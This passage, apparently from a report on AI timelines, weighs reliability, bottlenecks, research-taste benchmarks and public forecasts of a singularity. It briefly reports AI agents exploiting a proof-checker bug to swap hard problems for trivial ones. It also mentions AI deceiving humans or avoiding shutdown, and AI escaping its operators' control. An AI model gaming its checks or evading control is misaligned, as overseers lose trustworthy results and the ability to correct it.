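| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
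| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To move a system down one row of the table, engineers have to remove nine-tenths of its remaining errors. It can then do jobs about ten times as long with the same reliability. The errors that are left tend to come from unusual situations, such as an officer stepping out of view.

Waymo's figures show 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car has about a 99.5% chance of completing an average mile without help and about a 61% chance of completing 100 miles. The service still works because a car that stops and asks for help usually loses only a few minutes. The incidents in construction zones were more serious because the cars kept driving instead of stopping.

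The model that set METR's May 2026 record could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, that model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about eight minutes (186 × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.8). Newer models do better, but under the same assumption, the tasks they complete with 80% success would still be about 22 times as long as those they complete with 99% success.

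The formula underestimates how often an agent will succeed if it can notice and correct its own mistakes. An agent that catches and repairs nine errors in ten raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, so it completes a hundred-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Self-correction works best where a test reveals the error, as in programming, and less well when nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right.

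A system may also be less reliable in a workplace than in its tests. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions repeated what doctors already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where safety matters, use lags decades behind invention.

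Liability makes buyers more cautious still. A company that runs a million jobs a year at 99.9% reliability is responsible for 1,000 failures. It will hardly notice 1,000 clumsy emails, but if each failure is a wrong dose of a drug, it will keep a person checking every job, which limits how fast the work can go.

### Twice the code, a third more releases

Programming shows what happens when AI speeds up one step and people still do the next. In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed program changes, which colleagues normally review before adding. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

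The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with use. A comparison of each developer's output before and after starting with AI, adjusted for company-wide changes using other developers' output in the same month, showed a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling affected all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

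The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring, but that measure would not capture bugs that nobody had found yet or code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewing came under strain. Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

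In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both how much code developers wrote with AI and how much software they released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

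The two studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests rose about 2.5-fold, close to the doubling at the company. He and colleagues did not measure releases. Counting releases may also understate progress, because a team that releases once a month can put more into each release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before (X) with human effort (H). They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, output at one stage is:

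Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21%, and even an infinite X would raise it by only 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but Y still has a ceiling with any weights as long as H is fixed.

Customers are another bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

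### Can agents do the integration too?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of societal change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they disagree that superintelligence will simply remove the human and organisational obstacles, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies. They have just founded a research organisation to study AI's bottlenecks, so they have some stake in those bottlenecks being important.

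One objection is that much organisational work is mental work, which agents could also do. They could connect a new system to old databases, rewrite procedures, train staff and review other agents' output. In Demirer and colleagues' formula, this would raise H along with X, and output doubles if both double. Demirer and colleagues accept that the bottleneck could ease if AI's code needs less review or if AI takes over later stages.

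The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to automate code review. The share of its pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and towards the end it let some changes through without human approval. This eased within months a bottleneck that might have held the company back for years. But the company was a favourable case, because it set no limit on spending on AI tools and its managers wanted the change. AI also helped least with older code, which banks, hospitals and governments have a great deal of. Developers' output rose 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in earlier ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

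Integration is also hard to check automatically. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by the best agents. Fitting a new system into a hospital is closer to an open-ended task. Agents are improving quickly, so people's advantage at such work may be temporary.

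Some delays come from needing permission or having to wait, and more capable agents won't remove those by themselves. Waymo can write a fix overnight, but California decides when the company's cars may return to the freeway. In medicine, AI may find new drugs quickly, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think people too often end the discussion there. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to accept the results.

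## Would slow physical progress prevent a singularity, or only delay its effects?

In September 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the singularity had "already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed", as Tabarrok (2026) quotes him in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

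People who doubt the singularity because of batteries and power stations would give more weight to the dishwasher. Their argument has three premises:

1. Batteries, power stations and robots improve slowly.
2. AI can't improve itself rapidly unless they improve quickly too.
3. AI won't make them improve much faster any time soon.

Together, these imply that there will be no singularity soon.

Few people dispute that physical technology improves slowly, at least in measures such as energy per kilogram. Kokotajlo and others who expect a software-only singularity deny that AI needs better physical technology to improve itself. Aschenbrenner also expected physical progress to speed up as robots built factories that make more robots.

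Someone who accepts that AI could improve itself can still conclude that houses, transport and energy supply will change slowly. The 2024 Nautilus essay came close to this position, since it accepted that AI would soon improve its own algorithms. But slow physical change would only delay the effects of a singularity.

### Amdahl's law

The usual mathematical version of the bottleneck argument is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

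1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of a 100-day research project a hundred times faster. The 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 days remain, so the project takes 20.8 days and runs about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than five times faster.

A ceiling of five is still high, because it would fit ten years of AI research into two. The ceiling can also rise. Much of the slow part of AI research is running experiments, which take chips and time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, points out that even superhumanly fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. But if AI could learn as much from half the experiments, the 20 days would become 10 and the ceiling would double.

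### Can AI manage with fewer experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. The researchers wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single GPU for each attempt. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code so that a model couldn't score higher by being a better programmer. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

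If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Each run did one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 means less waiting. In the 100-day project, it would cut the 20 slow days to 8.7. The whole project would then take 9.5 days, making it about 10.5 times faster instead of 4.8 times.

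It is risky to assume that the multiplier will keep doubling every three months. Scoring a result usually took under ten minutes, and one GPU is far less computing power than AI companies use. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but they are pulling ahead of it more gradually. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sudden acceleration.

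None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds.

TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. However, the benchmark measures agreement with people's opinions, and nobody ran the proposed research to check them.

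An economic model shows how much the choice of experiments could matter. In a 2026 paper summarised by Jaffe and Sherburn, Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own. For this to happen in their model, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research effort by about 17%. They estimated the actual effect at about 9%, which is too little, but left out AI's skill at choosing experiments.

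Jaffe and Sherburn found that this skill doubles every 4.6 points, or grows by about 16% a point. Adding it to the model makes the process self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, as long as AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers and experiments take more than about 30%, the process isn't self-sustaining anywhere in that range. In this model, at least, a fairly small share of spending on human researchers could therefore stop an intelligence explosion.

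Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's August model. This raised the model's probability of a singularity driven by better research taste alone from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations because the figures rest on the assumption that what happens on one GPU also happens in a frontier laboratory.

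### Limits other than chips and power

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, only one of which is mainly about resources such as money, energy and chips. They consider the "Evaluation Problem" one of the most plausible barriers to self-improvement. An AI that redesigns itself needs a way to tell whether the new version is better, and nobody knows how to test general intelligence beyond the human level. In one experiment they describe, AI agents that were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker that let them replace hard problems with trivial ones, and the trick spread through the group.

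Another possible bottleneck is that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They answer that it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year.

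Part of that growth depends on making and buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing and only algorithms improved, an 18-fold increase would take about 2.6 years, which is slower but still far faster than training people.

The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing intelligence would itself prevent a runaway. If a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

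In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that such an AI could copy itself and get 100%. Branwen also rejects the wider argument that AI can't do much better than people because many important problems quickly become too hard for any computer as they grow. That difficulty usually applies to finding exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is one such problem, yet by 2007 a computer had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

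Branwen adds that some of these limits rest on unproven conjectures, which might be false. In October 2026, AI produced a computer-checked proof that one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

Small advantages can also have large consequences. Branwen calculates that a chess program winning 94% of its games against the world's best player would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

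This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns would make AI unimportant, but it doesn't show that AI would improve quickly. Branwen also argues that an AI can meet steeply rising computational demands by using more computing power, but that requires chips and electricity, which are subject to physical limits. Still, AI doesn't have to improve forever to cause a singularity. Branwen compares it to a runaway train, which only has to escape its operators' control.

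### Could AI speed up the physical world?

Sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that physical technology will stay slow. Genewein and colleagues describe an "Embodied Bottleneck", in which AI may propose a new law of physics or a biological mechanism very quickly but real experiments are needed to confirm it. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects can move only so fast, and computers can't simulate new organisms or the weather precisely for long.

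CATL, for example, claims that its sodium battery cell lasts 10,000 charging cycles. If a test takes an hour to charge the cell and an hour to discharge it, 10,000 cycles take 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years. An AI chemist could test a thousand new designs at once but would still wait 2.3 years for the first complete result. It could save much of that time by learning to predict from early wear which cells will last, but somebody would have to check those predictions before relying on them for a new chemistry.

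The physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion is an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories, mines and power stations that make more robots. Slow improvement in batteries wouldn't prevent one, because the growth would come from making more machines rather than better ones. For example, the energy stored per kilogram of lithium-ion cell roughly tripled from 1991 to 2018, while annual sales of the cells grew more than ten-thousandfold.

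The speed of an industrial explosion would depend on how long the whole system, including the mines and power stations, takes to double. A million robots would become a billion in ten years if the system doubled every year, and in fifty if it doubled every five years.

Chip-making suggests that some doublings would be slow. In 2021, a chip shortage cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in sales. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that chipmakers had every reason to hurry but still couldn't meet demand within three years. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. The most advanced machines for printing chips are the size of a bus and cost about $200 million each, and their only manufacturer had made about 150 by late 2022.

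These delays reflect how fast people can build such things, so they are only a rough guide to how fast robots could. Robots could work through the night, and AI could plan the work better. But they would start with today's factories and machine tools, so the first doublings would happen at closer to today's speed.

### When the slow parts take most of the money

Economists apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. Where productivity hardly rises, as in live music or nursing, costs go up because employers have to compete with wages elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who made the idea famous.

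Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always want the two in the same proportion. If the things AI can make become 100 times cheaper, people can afford only about twice as much of everything, and 99% of their spending goes to the things AI can't make. Further growth then depends almost entirely on those things. Genewein and colleagues observe that such bottlenecks also increase the pressure to automate whatever remains.

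The economist John Quiggin described a similar split in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Outside computing and communications, he wrote, progress had "slowed to a crawl", and the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier. Anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach Australia from the American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship.

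The late book is a weak example of a physical limit, because its text no longer has to travel by ship. Quiggin's main argument is about how many other activities can escape physical limits in the same way. As computing gets cheaper, people might use it for much the same things as before at almost no cost, and its contribution to growth would fade towards zero. Alternatively, digital methods might take over more and more of the economy, which would then grow at the pace of Moore's law.

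He expressed the choice as the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the elasticity (ε) is constant, total spending on computing changes in proportion to:

price^(1 − ε)

If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold in twenty years. Spending on computing would then quadruple if the elasticity were 1.2, but fall to a quarter if it were 0.8. Computing's share of the economy would stay steady only if the elasticity were very close to 1, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge".

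He cites communications as an example of what happens when an industry becomes digital, and says its annual progress jumped from 4 or 5% to 70% around 1990. The 70% figure may be too high. Going from a 2,400-baud modem to one-megabit broadband in fifteen years is an improvement of about 50% a year, which is still about ten times the old rate.

Quiggin also suggested that the elasticity might stay close to 1 because some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for steady improvement. He originally called these problems "polynomial", a mistake he acknowledged when a reader corrected him, but it doesn't affect the economic argument.

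In 2005 he wasn't convinced that the singularity was near, but he refused to rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. That conclusion was more open than the title of his October 2026 repost, "The Singularity has been postponed", suggests. He reposted the review again on 29 November with a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). There he writes that superintelligent agents would make AI grow so fast that it took over the economy. Without them, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unaffected, and investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds this second outcome "a bit more plausible", though he says no one can tell for sure.

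Electricity use suggests that the elasticity has been above 1 so far. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so they must have done at least 15 times as much work. But investors paid for some of that growth in the hope of future customers, so it doesn't show what customers will pay for. The elasticity also depends on what AI can do. If agents learn to do many more kinds of work, demand will rise for that reason alone, so Quiggin's argument is inconclusive without a forecast of AI's abilities.

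### Ten steps to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to quantify all the obstacles together. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote their paper for a contest about the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, which they took to mean AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

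| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Manufacturers produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
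| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.4%.

The 60% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the robot step still looks reasonable. They considered robots much worse than human bodies but thought that progress in AI would help. They also noted that Tesla took 13 years from launching its first car to making a million cars in one year. Brooks's doubts about dexterity and Bank of America's expectation that household humanoids will become common only in the 2040s are both compatible with their estimate.

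For the chip step, they imagined AI doing 10% of the world's work in 2038 on chips 100 times as efficient as those of 2023. This would take between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers and between 30 and 3,000 gigawatts of power. At the time, the world was making about two million advanced wafers a year. The low power figure matches the AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025, though today's chips fall far short of the assumed efficiency. The high one is around four-fifths of all the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030. Because the range is so wide, the 46% estimate reflects little more than ignorance.

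The cost step lowers the total most, and it now looks much too pessimistic for mental work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought AGI was 80% likely to need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that. The model Krause ran on an iPhone performs about 10¹¹ operations a second, a billionth of the lower figure. In server tests, it fixed three-quarters of a standard set of software bugs. Fixing bugs is only one skill, so the comparison doesn't show how much computing power AGI needs. In TasteVal, however, the average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly for about 75 hours of the expert's time. The AI therefore cost less than $4 for each expert hour it replaced.

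If the cost step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. If the robot and chip steps were certain too, it would be 9%.

Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities can also understate the chance that all of them succeed, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose that five steps are necessary and that AI is equally likely to be easy, giving each step a 90% chance, or hard, giving each a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. The real chance of all five is 30%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The correct calculation gives the first step 50%, the second 82% and the third 89%, since each success makes it more likely that AI is easy.

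Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw this danger and insisted that they had avoided it. They assumed, for example, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today and face a greater risk of war and regulation. Their method is valid if they adjusted the numbers enough, but it is very hard to estimate the probability of the tenth step while assuming that the first nine have succeeded. If AI could do most research by 2035, for instance, it would give engineers a great deal of help with robots, chips and running costs all at once.

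Even if 0.4% were correct, we could infer little from it about whether a singularity is near. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state that "expensive superhuman AGI" would not meet their definition. Their calculation would count a data centre full of AI researchers as a failure if each cost $1,000 an hour and they had no robots, even though the data centre might be improving itself faster than anyone could follow.

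## What does the public expect, and what shapes those expectations?

In 2018, ordinary Americans expected human-level AI decades sooner than AI researchers did. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults to estimate the likelihood of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human today. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their GovAI report, gives the median answers as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

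Zhang and Dafoe then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2026. The same method had given 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

Some of this 35-year gap may come from the definitions, because researchers were asked about machines that could beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe thought this mattered little, because their small 2017 pilot survey, which they describe as using the researchers' definition, also produced early dates. But the pilot question, as they print it, requires only "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also a lower standard. Wording can easily have an effect this large, since it moved the researchers' median by 69 years in the 2023 survey.

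Some people probably also answered near 50% because they had no idea. According to AI Impacts, a quarter of the 2,021 people the Brookings Institution surveyed that year said they weren't sure whether robots would take over most human activities within 30 years.

Even so, the public's date now looks better than the researchers'. By 2023, researchers had moved their median to an earlier date, 2047. If AI that matches people at nearly everything arrives around 2030, the public's 2018 estimate will have been off by a few years and the researchers' earlier estimate by three decades. That would not show that the public understood AI better, because Zhang and Dafoe asked for numbers rather than reasons.

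### Six questions, six answers

Later surveys are hard to compare. *Public opinion on AI safety* summarises a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to digital minds. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll of Americans conducted for the firm Public First. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes conducted between June and October 2024.

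Two American polls followed in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports the results.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | How likely are machines that do almost all tasks better than the median human? | Median 54% by 2028 |
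| *Public opinion on AI safety*, US, 2023 | When will AI reach human level? | Median five years from then |
| Dupont and colleagues, US, 2024 | When will someone first develop an AI as smart as a human? | 55% say by the end of the 2030s |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Will AI lead to computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans? | 28% say yes |
| Bryson Gillette, US, autumn 2025 | Will anyone develop AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks? | 67% say yes |
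| YouGov in Android Central, US, October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will never surpass human intelligence? | 61% say somewhat or very likely |

The two polls from autumn 2025 seem to contradict each other, although both surveyed American adults within the same month. YouGov's results also conflict with one another, since 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% called both outcomes likely. Perhaps many people use "somewhat likely" for anything that could well happen, rather than for a chance above 50%.

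Among the Swedes, 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected machines that could do all jobs. This may be sensible rather than another contradiction, because a machine could outwit every government and still be unable to repair a roof or wash a patient.

Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording made people more sceptical. Their question resembles the one about full automation of labour, for which AI researchers gave much later dates than for the one about tasks. It also let people answer only that AI will or will not lead to such machines. Most of those who expected the machines also gave a date. Going by those dates, 13% of all respondents expected them within ten years, while 57% expected major medical breakthroughs in that time.

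Two YouGov polls show that people's ratings of AI depend heavily on whom they compare it with. In *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 47% of Americans aged 45 and over rated AI worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 31% rated it the same or better. Among younger adults, 38% rated it worse and 48% the same or better. AI did much better when respondents compared it with particular people. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) offered 14 comparisons, including one with the respondents themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more people rated above AI than below it.

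### Has the public become slower than the experts?

The surveys don't show that it has. Pollsters have to repeat the same question to measure a change in opinion, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

The few survey questions about dates that have been repeated do not show people expecting AI advances later than before. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on the Sentience Institute's surveys, found that people expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021. In Public First's polling, 56% of respondents in 2023 and 55% in 2024 expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s.

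YouGov has asked about 1,000 Americans the same question twice a year since January 2021. According to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), people choose between statements such as that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that they will be able to become so, or that they never will. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports that in a YouGov tracker in Britain, 50% expected robots to be able to surpass human intelligence and 19% did not. Neither question covers timing, so even a clear trend in the answers would not show whether people had changed when they expect it to happen.

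Apart from those who thought human-level AI already existed, the American public in 2024 may have expected it no sooner than researchers did. The researchers' median forecast was 2047. In Public First's poll, 55% of respondents expected it before 2040, but 28% thought it already existed. If the 55% includes them, only 27% expected it to arrive between 2024 and 2039. That is fewer than two in five of the remaining respondents, who include people who thought it would never happen.

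People who believe that human-level AI exists may have a low standard for it, but not everyone does. Over 40% of respondents thought that an AI could not match human intelligence unless it had emotions, so a high score on a mathematics test would not be enough for them.

Experts' forecasts have also changed a lot since 2018, so the public could fall behind them without changing its mind. In one recent case, LEAP asked both its public sample and its experts to forecast the length of AI's longest software tasks, and the two groups gave similar answers.

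The other polls of 2026 are mostly about the speed and effects of AI. In May, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and 51% said it was moving faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). A slight majority had also said it was moving faster than expected in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as had 51% in a Public First poll two years earlier. That half the country still gives this answer suggests that many people's expectations haven't caught up with the pace of AI, although some may just mean that AI is in the news a lot.

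### Who expects the most?

Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge by asking whether AI could already do each of 16 things. Among high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. But only 59% of people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge expected it. Similarly, in the Swedish results, people who rated their own knowledge highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence.

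The test measures more than knowledge. People got credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans or act to avoid being shut down, so people who are most impressed by AI would tend to score well and also to expect more of it.

Respondents were more skeptical of an intelligence explosion. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told them that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents expected it to follow quickly. Most people seem to accept that AI could become very capable but doubt the rapid feedback that would lead to a singularity.

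### How 2047 became six months

In 2025, Popular Mechanics ran the headline "Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months". The story goes back to Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, a compilation of 8,590 predictions on the website of AIMultiple, a technology research firm. The May 2025 version concluded that surveys of AI researchers pointed to about 2040.

The total consists of 5,288 people in surveys of researchers and other experts, 3,290 answers on the forecasting site Metaculus and 12 prominent individuals. Two of those individuals, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted 2026. In 2020, Metaculus users also predicted 2026, but for a much easier milestone, a "weakly general" AI system. The six months in the headline probably comes from these 2026 dates, which were only months away in 2025. The headline therefore reflects some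 of the earliest dates in the collection, and including thousands of surveyed researchers in the total makes the claim seem better supported, although they did not make it.

Other details changed before they reached readers. The researchers saw an even chance by 2047, but Dilmegani listed the date as 2040. Live Science covered an earlier version of the compilation in *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* and turned the even chance into a deadline, writing that the survey suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest".

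The word "singularity" also came from the compilation, where Dilmegani uses it as another name for AGI. Readers who take it to mean a runaway process that nobody can predict or control would read the headline as a far stronger claim. In most of the surveys, respondents estimated only when machines would match or outperform people.

Dilmegani has since corrected the 2040 to 2047. But the summary at the top of the November 2026 version of *AGI/Singularity* now puts AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s, while the text below it says that most surveys of researchers indicate 2047 to 2061. The earlier range matches the predictions of company heads and some forecasting sites. It may well prove right, because many of the surveys are old, one from 2009. Still, people who read only the summary will not learn that the surveyed researchers gave later dates.

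Even accurate news coverage would probably make AI seem closer than surveys do. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has less reason to announce it than someone who expects it soon, and editors have less reason to publish the later date.

### Promises that create obligations

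Forecasts can also change what happens. The Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente studied how promises about technology become requirements. Researchers promise a result to win support. Once funders and rivals accept that the result is possible, they expect somebody to deliver it, and the researchers have to work towards it or explain why they failed. In 2006 Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues brought such work together under the name "sociology of expectations". They argued that expectations attract money and attention, and coordinate people who have never met.

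Moore's law is a good example, because chipmakers used it as a target. Forecasts of AGI could work similarly. Suppose the head of an AI company predicts AGI within three years and investors believe it. The company can now raise money for chips and data centres, but it has also promised returns that only very capable AI could provide. Rivals invest too, in case the forecast is right. Utilities plan new power stations for the data centres, and students choose careers in AI. All this makes rapid progress more likely than it was before the forecast.

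*World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* argues that the ways ordinary people imagine life with AI also affect its design and the policies that govern it.

Promises can attract money, but money overcomes some obstacles more easily than others. It can pay for more chips and researchers, but it didn't make the lithium-air battery practical, and it hasn't prevented delays to solid-state batteries. A confident forecast of AGI is therefore partly self-fulfilling if AI research lacks money, and much less so if it lacks an idea that nobody knows how to find.

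The consultancy Gartner's well-known hype cycle describes how expectations of a technology change over time. After a breakthrough, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Critics object that the height of the curve measures nothing definite and that Gartner's analysts place each technology on it by judgment. Some technologies disappear after the peak, and others spread without any trough. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and found that few technologies had passed through the stages in order.

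American opinion of AI doesn't fit the curve well either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier and close to the 40% of 2023. In the hype cycle, people lose interest because the technology does less than they had hoped, but many Americans seem to like AI less because they think it works. Gallup found that Americans have come to rate AI as more capable. Since 2023, the share who say it drives a car worse than people do has fallen by seven points, and the share who say this about medical advice has fallen by five. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years has risen to 79%.

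### Who gains from which forecast?

Dilmegani observes that entrepreneurs, who benefit from interest in AI, predict earlier dates than researchers do. Company heads can also gain from warnings about AI, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to follow than for a small rival.

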